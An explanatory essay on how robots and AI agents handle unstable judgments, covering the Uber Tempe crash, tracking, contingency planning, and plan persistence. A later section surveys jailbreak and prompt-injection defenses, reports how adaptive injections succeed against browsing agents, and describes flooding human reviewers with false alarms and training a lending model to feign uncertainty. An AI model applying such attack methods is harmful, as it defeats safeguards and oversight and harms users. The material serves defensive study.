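Roboticists call an extreme form of excessive caution the freezing-robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in 2010. Suppose a robot 0.6 meters wide is moving along a corridor 4 meters wide toward a pedestrian. The area where the pedestrian might be is half a meter wide now and widens by a meter with each second the robot looks ahead. Three seconds ahead, it is 3.5 meters wide, and the remaining half meter is too narrow for the robot. Every path that takes longer than three seconds looks unsafe, so the robot stops, even though the pedestrian would almost certainly have stepped aside.

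More accurate predictions of where each person is going don't fully solve this, because a dense crowd may have no free path until people make room. The robot needs a model of how people respond to it. It can also move a short distance, keep enough room to stop, and plan again with new observations.

Too many checks can stop a software agent from acting. If ten independent checks each block 5% of good actions, together they block about 40%. Sending every blocked action to a person doesn't solve the problem, because the person's time is limited. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of which are wrong, and one reviewer can check 240 alarms a day.

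| | Sensitive monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions flagged | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Right actions flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Total alarms | 585 | 169 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 41% |
| Wrong actions the reviewer sees | about 37 | 70 |

The sensitive monitor flags more errors, but the reviewer only has time to check 41% of its alarms and so sees about half as many errors as with the stricter monitor. Reviewing the riskiest alarms first would reduce the difference. The table assumes that the reviewer judges every alarm correctly, but someone who finds that 85% of alarms are false may start approving actions without looking closely.

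### Entering and leaving a cautious mode

A single threshold can make an agent switch repeatedly between normal and cautious modes. Suppose the agent asks before every action when its agreement score is below 70% and works normally otherwise. If the score hovers around 70%, the agent will keep switching.

The usual remedy is to set separate thresholds for entering and leaving the cautious mode, as a thermostat does for turning heat on and off. Here, the agent enters the mode when a score is below 70% and leaves it only after two consecutive scores of at least 85%.

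| Agreement score | 72% | 68% | 71% | 69% | 73% | 68% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | normal | cautious | normal | cautious | normal | cautious | normal | normal | normal |
| Two thresholds | normal | cautious | cautious | cautious | cautious | cautious | cautious | cautious | normal |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of mode changes from six to two. The gap between the thresholds has to be wide enough to allow for noise in the score. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, an agreement score from ten samples has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so one score above 85% could easily be due to chance. With 50 samples, the standard deviation is about six points. Requiring several high scores in a row also helps, if each score comes from fresh samples.

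A cautious mode can fail to serve its purpose if it is too easy to leave. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found a similar flaw in a Ford system that warns distracted drivers. A brief glance at the road reset the alert timer, so the system did not effectively prevent drivers from looking away repeatedly. The Cruise taxi likewise left its safest state almost as soon as it reached it.

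If the cautious mode is too hard to leave, a car may stay stopped in traffic or a customer may be kept waiting. Where possible, an agent should leave the mode because it has resolved the cause of its uncertainty, for example when the user has answered its question or a new observation has ruled out one interpretation. A high agreement score alone could mean that the model is repeating the same error.

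## Keeping history and plans when the interpretation changes

Uber's test car first detected the pedestrian in Tempe 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The car was then about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 mph, and hard braking would have stopped it in less than 100 feet. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the car lost that time because its software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. With each change, the software stopped using what it had recorded about her movement.

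### The crash in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk. The software predicted an object's path by combining its earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. Objects labeled "other", meaning unknown, had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

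| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
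| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her on the right. That would have made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. When the software relabeled her 0.3 seconds later, it predicted she would be fully in the car's path, and the swerve was no longer possible.

The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. By then, the strongest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, so it planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

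Removing the pause would probably not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at around 30 mph, so an earlier response would have helped more.

Positions in the NTSB's final report show what the software could have predicted. The pedestrian was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she was about 20 feet from it and had just entered the left through lane, so she was moving at roughly 6 feet per second. The lane was 13.6 feet wide, and at that pace she would reach the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact. According to the software's log, she was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. Calculating her speed from two positions would therefore have given a good forecast while the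 car was still 243 feet away, whether the software classified her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. Live measurements are noisier than positions reconstructed by investigators, but the forecast could have been much less accurate and still been useful.

The NTSB blames other flaws besides the discarded history. The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

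Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version. The new version labeled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 meters away, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and it tested several changes together, including the removal of the pause and a new goal for pedestrians crossing mid-block. Because the new version also labeled her correctly early on, the simulation is weak evidence of how well the software handles a label that keeps changing.

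### Storing observations apart from labels

An agent can avoid this failure by keeping two records. One holds timestamped observations, such as positions, speeds and events. The other holds the agent's current label for the object. When the agent changes the label, it updates only the second record.

The definition of state in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) helps explain why the first record matters. A system's state is the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines how it will evolve. For a moving object, position isn't enough, because two objects in the same place can be moving in different directions. When Uber's software dropped the earlier positions, it lost the pedestrian's velocity and had only the label to predict from.

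Labels are still useful evidence. Gaglione, Soldi and colleagues (2020), in *Classification-Aided Multitarget Tracking Using the Sum-Product Algorithm*, built a tracker that estimates each object's position, velocity and hidden class, such as commercial ship, military ship or fishing boat. The tracker uses a table of error rates, which lists how often the classifier gives each label to objects of each class. When an object receives a label, the tracker multiplies its current probability for each class by the chance that an object of that class would get that label, then rescales the results to add up to one.

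In their simulations, the classifier was right 85% of the time and gave each possible wrong output 5% of the time. The table applies those rates to a ship whose label changes and then changes back. It leaves out the small chance, which the tracker also allows for, that the ship's class really changed.

| Latest label | Commercial | Military | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
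| Commercial | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| Military | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| Commercial | 94% | 6% | 0.3% |

The conflicting label makes the tracker unsure of the class, as it should, but the ship's recorded course is unaffected.

Gaglione and colleagues simulated six objects that moved toward one another and then turned. A tracker that didn't use the classifier's labels often confused the objects after the turn. With an average of 20 false detections per sensor at each step, using the labels cut the tracking error from 12.7 to 6.0 meters with one sensor and from 11.6 to 4.5 meters with two. This comparison doesn't measure the harm done by Uber's design, because the tracker without labels didn't start afresh at every new label as Uber's did. The simulated classifier's mistakes were also independent from one step to the next, whereas mistakes in successive camera frames usually aren't. A real tracker designed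 as if its classifier's mistakes were independent would give too much weight to a repeated error.

An object's recorded movement can also help correct its label. *All Weather Perception* (2016) describes how to classify an object from its motion alone, by comparing its track with a model of how each kind of object moves and choosing the best fit. Something that crosses traffic lanes sideways at 6 feet per second is unlikely to be a car. Each time Uber's software changed the label, it ignored the track, which could have helped keep the label steadier.

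### Tracking several hypotheses

Sometimes an agent is unsure which observation belongs to which object. If two people pass each other behind a parked van, the person who comes out on the left may be either of them. A tracker that picks the more likely match immediately may attach one person's history to the other.

Multiple-hypothesis tracking puts off the choice by carrying all the possible matches forward, so that later measurements can settle which is right (*State Estimation*, 2026). Each hypothesis has a weight, which rises when new measurements fit its predictions and falls when they don't. But the number of hypotheses grows exponentially. With two possible matches at each step, there are 1,024 after 10 steps and about a million after 20. *Hypothesis Management in Situation-Specific Network Construction* (2013) describes the usual remedies, which are to drop very improbable hypotheses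 and combine others.

The same approach works for labels. In *Multi-target Joint Tracking and Classification Using the Trajectory PHD Filter* (2021), each tracked object has several class hypotheses, and each class has its own set of motion models.

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (45 mph) and detects an object 70 meters ahead, to the side of its lane. Over the past second, the object's distance from the lane has shrunk from 5.6 to 4.0 meters, so it is approaching the lane at 1.6 meters per second. The software keeps changing the object's label, but the label doesn't affect this speed, only how likely the object is to continue toward the lane. If it continues at the same speed, it will enter the lane in 2.5 seconds, one second before the car gets there.

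| Label | Probability of label | Chance that it keeps crossing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Pedestrian | 35% | 80% | 28% |
| Unknown | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The products add up to 58.5%. A rule that waited for one label to pass 50% would do nothing, although even the least worrying label gives a 40% chance of a collision course. The car should start slowing now. It can stop within 70 meters by braking at about 2.9 meters per second squared. If it waited one second, it would need to brake at 4, and if it waited two, at 6.7, close to the limit of 7 in Uber's software.

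The tracker can safely combine the hypotheses into one speed estimate because they agree on the speed, but combining their predicted paths could be a mistake. If a cyclist will either cross the road or turn to ride along it, the average of the two paths is a diagonal that the cyclist would never take. The tracker should keep the two paths separate for the planner.

### One first move for several futures

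Contingency planning uses the separate futures. The agent looks for a first move that is acceptable under every reading still in play, and prepares a different continuation for each. *RACP* (2024) describes a version for driving in which the planner minimizes a cost of the form

J_shared + Σ p(λ) · J_λ,

where J_shared is the cost of the common first part, λ is a possible intention of another road user, p(λ) is its probability and J_λ is the cost of the continuation prepared for it. The plans separate at a branching time, by which the method assumes the other road user's intention is known.

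Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision, 10 for a full stop, and 1 for slowing down for one second before driving on. The last two columns use the example's 59% chance of crossing and a 5% chance.

| Plan | Cost if it crosses | Cost if it doesn't | Average at 59% | Average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on regardless | 1,000 | 0 | 590 | 50 |
| Stop regardless | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slow for one second, then stop or drive on | 10 | 1 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

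The branching plan is best in both cases, but its relative advantage over stopping is much larger when the danger is unlikely. A car that stopped completely for every 5% chance of danger would make little progress on a busy street.

The result depends on knowing the answer at the branching time. If one crossing in a hundred still looked harmless after a second, the branching plan's average penalty at 59% would rise from 6.3 to 12.2, and stopping regardless would be better. A label that is still alternating at the branching time is a good reason to extend the shared part of the plan, but the shared part becomes more restrictive as it gets longer, and eventually becomes a full stop.

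A planner that replans from scratch instead takes the most probable reading at each cycle, finds the best complete plan for it and carries out the first part. *CoPlanner* (2025) describes the classical form of this as committing to one most likely future. If the most probable reading keeps switching between two options, the plan switches too. A car that steers left for one and right for the other may end up going straight at the obstacle. The swerve that Uber's software planned was safe only if the object stayed still, and the software had no branch for the case where it kept moving. Contingency planners also replan at every cycle, but each new plan allows for the other readings.

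*Contingencies from Observations* (2021) set out to test whether planners without contingencies fail in opposite ways in simulated traffic. Its hypotheses were that an underconfident planner would freeze in some situations and that a planner that predicts everyone's joint movements without branching would drive unsafely.

The main obstacle is computation. Five road users with two possible intentions each can combine in 32 ways, and ten can combine in 1,024. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that methods that also model how road users respond to one another are still hard to run in real time in dense traffic. *CoPlanner* limits the computation by generating a limited number of shared first segments and sampling a limited number of futures for each. It then picks a plan that performs well across the sampled futures, so a danger missing from the sample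 doesn't affect the choice.

### Holding on to an outdated plan

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep to a plan after the reasons for it no longer hold. Some persistence is necessary, though. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending to do something is more than wanting it most. Someone who intends to catch a noon flight normally stops debating whether to go, works out how to get to the airport and turns down lunch invitations. Treating the question as settled saves time for people who can't deliberate endlessly, and it lets others rely on them. But if the airline cancels the flight, it would be foolish not to reconsider.

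In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured this tradeoff with simulated agents on a grid where targets appeared and vanished. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly because they spent less time planning, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly because they stopped chasing targets that had disappeared. Committed agents also improved if they reconsidered after certain events, such as the loss of the target.

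A simple model shows how often an agent should reconsider its plan. Suppose reconsidering takes c units of effort, the plan becomes outdated with a small probability q at each step, and every step on an outdated plan wastes w units. An agent that reconsiders every k steps loses about c/k + qwk/2 units per step, which is lowest at k = √(2c/(qw)). If c and w are both 1, the agent should reconsider every ten steps when q is 2% and every five when q is 8%. If w is 100 and c is still 1, it should reconsider at every step even when q is 2%. An agent should therefore reconsider its plan before taking irreversible actions, however stable the plan has been.

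An unstable judgment can look like a change in the world. An agent that reconsiders its plan whenever a label changes will keep interrupting itself, but one that ignores label changes will miss real changes. It seems better to reconsider when something undermines the reason for the plan. If a car is slowing because an object is moving toward its lane, the car still has that reason to slow when the object's label changes from "bicycle" to "pedestrian", but not when the object stops. When the reason is itself a noisy score, separate thresholds for adopting and dropping the plan can help, as they do for entering and leaving a cautious mode.

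Researchers on self-driving cars have tried designing planners to stay close to their earlier plans. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes MomAD, a planner that generates 18 candidate paths, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. It picks the one closest to its previous plan, then refines it using information from earlier plans. MomAD measures the distance between two paths as the largest gap between any point on one and the nearest point on the other, so a candidate that follows the old plan for five seconds and then veers off still counts as far away. On a set of only 17 turning scenes, MomAD's planned paths had a 26% lower collision rate over a six-second horizon than those of an earlier planner.

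A follow-up, *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that old plans can do harm. It compared several ways of using past plans while keeping the rest of the system the same. Each row from the third onward adds a condition to the one above it.

| Past plans used | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| All, without selection | 1.01% |
| Only those made under the same driving command | 0.89% |
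| Also from an unbroken sequence of frames | 0.83% |
| Also matched to the most similar current path | 0.79% |
| Full selection | 0.76% |

Using every past plan was slightly worse than using none. A plan for a left turn is misleading once the navigation system has told the car to turn right. In MomADv2, a past plan that passes the validity checks gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/α) · exp(−k/β), where d is its distance from the current path, k is its age in planning cycles, and α and β set how quickly the weight falls as d and k increase. Longer memory didn't always help. On another driving benchmark, MomADv2 scored 88.2 with one past plan, 89.9 with four and 87.7 with eight.

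The differences in collision rate are small, and they come from an open-loop test, which compares planned paths with recorded traffic without having the car drive them. The method also relies on predefined commands to decide which memories are still valid. A change of command is unambiguous, unlike a change of label, which may be noise.

MomADv2 also separates raw records from interpretation by saving each plan as it was before memory influenced it. If it saved the adjusted plans instead, each one would influence the next, and a small error could grow.

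*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) presents a method for keeping a robot's motion continuous when it switches to a new plan. While the robot is still moving, the method holds fixed the movements the robot will carry out before the new plan is ready, then generates the rest of the plan to fit them.

Persistence makes movements smoother, but it can also hide a warning. A monitor like STAC measures disagreement between successive plans, and a planner that always chooses the candidate closest to its last plan reduces that disagreement. A developer who wants both smooth movement and the warning should run the monitor on the candidates before the planner chooses one.

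### What a language-model agent should keep

Language-model agents face the same problem when they discover they have misunderstood a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to "the Cambridge office" on June 9. The agent takes this to mean Cambridge, England, and starts planning the trip, but then finds an invitation with an address in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

| Entry in the agent's record | Kind of entry | What to do now |
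|---|---|---|
| The user wrote "the Cambridge office, June 9" | Observation | Keep |
| The office is in England | Interpretation | Replace |
| Booked a hotel in England, free to cancel until June 1 | Completed action | Keep the entry and cancel the booking |
| Told Priya she would have the itinerary by Friday | Promise | Keep |
| Take the 9:00 train, because the meeting starts at noon | Planned step and its reason | Drop the train but keep the noon deadline |

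If the agent started again with only the corrected request, it would book a second hotel and leave the company to pay for the first, and Priya might never get her itinerary. If it kept the whole plan, it might go on comparing trains from London. A record of completed actions also prevents repeats, such as paying the same refund twice.

The reason for each step determines how much of the plan to reopen. The train has to be dropped because it depends on the office being in England, but the promise to Priya doesn't depend on that and can stay. Computer scientists have used this idea for decades. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system" that records the justification for every belief, so that when an assumption fails, the program can find and withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. A language-model agent could do something similar by writing a short reason beside each planned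 step and naming the assumption behind it.

An agent should keep its observations in their original form. On a long task, it often has to condense its record to fit the model's input limit, and a summary such as "the user is going to England" makes an interpretation look like a fact. If the agent keeps the user's exact words, or a link to the stored text, it can reread them when it doubts its interpretation.

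The agent shouldn't undo everything at the first sign of a new reading, because the reading may change back and the agent could end up canceling and rebooking the hotel repeatedly. While both cities are possible, it could start with a step that suits either one, such as asking the user or booking only what it can cancel for free.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) provides some evidence that models hold on to early interpretations for too long. The researchers split complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models got the full instruction at once. Putting the same pieces together in a single message restored most of the performance, so the loss came mainly from receiving the information gradually. The models tended to fill gaps with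 assumptions, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on that attempt. The researchers advise users to gather what they have said so far and start a new conversation with it, which in effect keeps the observations and drops the interpretation. The models tested are now well behind the best, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Restarting also worked well for the web-research agents in *Last Step Matters*, but they had no outstanding bookings or promises. An agent that does should carry its record of them into the new run.

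Training a model to be more persistent could also make it worse at correcting itself, as happened when Ma and colleagues trained one to resist pressure. With an external record that has separate entries for observations, promises and completed actions, the model loses less when it changes its mind and doesn't need to be more persistent.

None of these experiments tests such a record directly, but a developer could do so in a copy of the environment. The developer would give an agent a misleading document halfway through a task, correct it a few steps later, and then compare the bookings, messages and unkept promises with those from runs without the document. Any difference that remains at the end would be a lasting effect of the temporary misreading.

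## Attacks that create or hide disagreement

Noise and missing knowledge cause many unstable judgments, but an attacker can cause them too. To make a classifier mislabel a photo, an attacker usually searches for a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice. The search often ends just past the boundary between two labels, so another small change can restore the original label. Such a change usually doesn't affect the label of an ordinary photo. A defender can therefore alter each input slightly and treat a changed judgment as a sign of tampering.

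### Altering inputs to expose an attack

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplified each image by using fewer colors or smoothing neighboring pixels. They rejected an image if the classifier's predictions for the original and simplified versions differed too much. The check caught 98% of manipulated images of handwritten digits and 85% of manipulated photos, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But none of the eleven attacks in that test was designed to evade the check. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger attacks evaded the check with little visible distortion. A stronger change probably moves the image further past the classifier's decision boundary, where simplifying it no longer restores the right label.

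Researchers later applied the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do something its safety training should prevent. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that alters a prompt in up to eight ways and raises an alarm if the model's responses diverge too much. Across 15 kinds of attack, the check was 86% accurate on text and 83% on images. It was more than 80% accurate on harmless prompts, which could still mean a false alarm on almost one in five. At that rate, nearly all the alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

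A related defense, SmoothLLM, scrambles some characters in each of several copies of the prompt, then refuses or complies according to the majority of the responses. A majority vote amplifies the more common response, so the defense works only if scrambling breaks the attack in most of the copies.

That depends on the attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares SmoothLLM with the paper's own method, DR-Smoothing, which scrambles each copy and then rewrites it as normal text. The table gives results for Vicuna, a small model from 2023.

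| Defense | Gibberish attacks that succeed | Fluent attacks that succeed | Fluent attacks adapted to the defense | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | – | 38% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 52% | 60% | 20% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 22% | 37% |

SmoothLLM stopped most attacks that add a gibberish string to the prompt, but only about half of those written in fluent language. It also halved the model's success at following ordinary instructions, because it scrambles the text the model receives.

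Tests on newer models are less encouraging. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 fluent jailbreaks on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with a version that paraphrases the prompt instead of scrambling it. These differences could be chance, but neither defense showed an improvement. Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defense, so the choice of model mattered much more than the defense.

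A fluent attack works through its meaning, which survives a few scrambled letters or a paraphrase, so the altered copies all get the same response, as copies of a harmless prompt would. In a test of another defense, Pratap and colleagues cut up to half of each prompt from the end and had a filter judge the shortened versions. Across 1,800 records, the filter never gave mixed verdicts on versions of the same prompt, so a search for disagreement would have found nothing. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak defenses, call this family of methods particularly effective against sophisticated attacks, but that seems right only for attacks that depend on their exact wording.

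Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. *GitInject* (2026) tested ten paraphrases of each of two injections against a coding agent. All of them worked in a configuration file, and none worked in the description of a proposed code change. Rewording the planted text would therefore not have exposed either attack, though the test covered only one model, with one run per paraphrase.

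It may work better to change the part of the input that the attacker doesn't control. *MELON* (2025) runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email, and the agent proposes forwarding a contract to a stranger. If the agent proposes the same action in the second run, the instruction probably came from an email, so agreement between the runs is the warning sign. The check compares tool calls, so it would presumably miss an injection that only distorts the summary.

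*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections on seven agents and 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, revising the injection after seeing the agent's response, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five. Against Sonnet 5, these adapted attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, and 8% when they had to change something in an application.

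Defenses that look strong against fixed attacks often fail against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 well-known defenses fully or substantially. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), dedicated detectors that flagged 1% of harmless inputs caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of injections, too few to block attacks on their own. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts may leave a trail, and Xu and colleagues note that detecting failed attempts can help an operator identify malicious clients. This doesn't help if the attacker practices on a private copy of the agent.

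### Certifying that a label won't change

For images, a defender can use randomized smoothing to prove how much tampering a label will withstand. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) established the method's exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

1. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. It classifies the copies and takes the most common label.
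3. It computes p, a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label.
4. If p is 50% or less, it abstains. Otherwise, it certifies the label within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker could therefore change one pixel by just under 0.64, or 100 pixels by just under 0.064 each, without changing the majority label.

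The proof considers the worst case, in which the boundary between the labels is flat and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. A change of size d moves the cloud of noisy copies d/σ standard deviations closer, so the label's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This stays above 50% as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a change of 0.5 could reduce the share from 90% to 61%, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

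Large radii take a lot of computation, because even unanimous copies can't show that p is 1. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, 100 unanimous copies certify a radius of 0.75, and 100,000 certify 1.91. Certifying one photo with about 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Choosing a label without a radius is faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photos, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. The noise also reduces accuracy. The best system for a radius of 0.5 labeled 67% of photos correctly, and only 49% were both correct and certified at that radius.

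The certificate guarantees that the label won't change, but not that the label is correct, so a stable error can be certified too. It also doesn't cover larger changes that a person would barely notice, such as moving the whole picture a few pixels to the left.

Text has no comparable measure of distance, since adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve it. SmoothLLM's own guarantee covers only attacks that add a string to the end of the prompt and that fail once enough of the string's characters change. For these attacks, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports success rates below 1% when SmoothLLM uses more than six copies of the prompt. The guarantee doesn't apply to attacks that depend on the meaning of the whole prompt.

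### Making errors look certain

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that make a system overconfident from attacks that make it underconfident. An attacker who wants a harmful action to go through needs to make the system overconfident, which can produce stable errors. The injections in the configuration file came close to producing such errors, since they worked under all ten wordings. Asking a second model may not help. Models share errors from training, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that an image manipulated to fool one network can also fool others.

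An attacker can also corrupt a model's confidence without changing any of its judgments. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that does this with small changes to images. Suppose a classifier labels nine images correctly, with confidence from 80% to 96% in steps of two points, and one wrongly, with confidence of 60%. Rejecting labels below 70% confidence stops the error. If the attacker raises the wrong label's confidence to 95%, any threshold high enough to reject it also rejects eight of the nine correct labels. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0.11 while accuracy stays at 90%, so an operator who tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice the attack. The attack also works with smaller changes than one that alters the label, because it doesn't have to push an image across a decision boundary.

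### Forcing the system to hesitate

The opposite attack makes a system's judgments unstable so that it stops or passes its work to people. The attacker doesn't have to know the right answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge could raise that uncertainty.

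Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for synonyms that would lower the confidence a model states. They tested two models that are now old, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Across three question sets and four ways of asking, average confidence fell by only about six percentage points, but 22% of the answers that had been right changed. Averaging over several samples didn't reliably protect the models. In one test with averaging, Llama's confidence fell from 90% to 74%. Most of the common defenses they tried either didn't help or made things worse.

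Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also make randomized smoothing abstain. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of 0.6 is inside the certified radius, so it can't change the true majority label, but it could lower that label's share from 90% to about 53%. With 100 copies, the software would then nearly always abstain. It would need roughly 2,600 copies for an even chance of finding a clear majority.

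*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes attackers who tamper with a classifier's training so they can make it abstain at will. The fallback must therefore be able to handle the system's full load, since tests on ordinary data show only how often it is needed when no one is attacking. Safety filters can have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can exploit a filter's false alarms to block legitimate users' requests.

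If the fallback is a person, the attacker can flood the review queue with false alarms. The reviewer with time for 240 alarms a day could check every alarm from the stricter monitor and see 70 real errors. If an attacker added 1,000 false alarms, the reviewer could check only a fifth of the alarms and would see about 14 of the 70 errors. Letting unreviewed actions through would be worse, because the attacker could use the flood to get a harmful action through without review. A developer can limit how many reviews each account may trigger, but this won't stop an attacker who has many accounts or who plants text on pages that other people's agents read.

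### Feigned uncertainty

Sometimes the operator gains from the model's hesitation. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about those people. It then sends them through a review so burdensome that many give up, while regulators see few rejections and an accurate model.

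For the targeted applicants, the training pushes the model's probabilities toward an even split, with a small bonus ε for the right label. With C labels, the right label's target probability is ε + (1 − ε)/C. For two labels and ε = 0.2, that is 60%, so the model still predicts the right label, but its confidence falls below an abstention threshold of, say, 70%. In a test on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy for this group stayed at about 94%.

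The manipulation can be detected by testing calibration, though not by testing accuracy, because predictions made with 60% confidence should not be right 94% of the time. In the affected range of confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy was only 11 percentage points, presumably because some genuinely doubtful cases fell in the same range. Over all applicants, the calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%, since the targeted group made up about 2% of the data. The proposed check therefore examines each range of confidence separately.

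The auditor supplies test cases with known outcomes, and the lender runs its model on them. The lender uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it. The proof shows that the scores came from the lender's model and that the gap between scores and outcomes stays within an agreed limit in every score range. It took 0.42 seconds per loan case on a laptop. For an image classifier, it was estimated to take 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images, and a large language model would presumably take far longer.

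The check works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the targeted group. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate rather than proof of intent. An investigator could start by comparing the model's abstention rate and accuracy across groups of applicants, looking for groups where its predictions are usually right but it almost always abstains.
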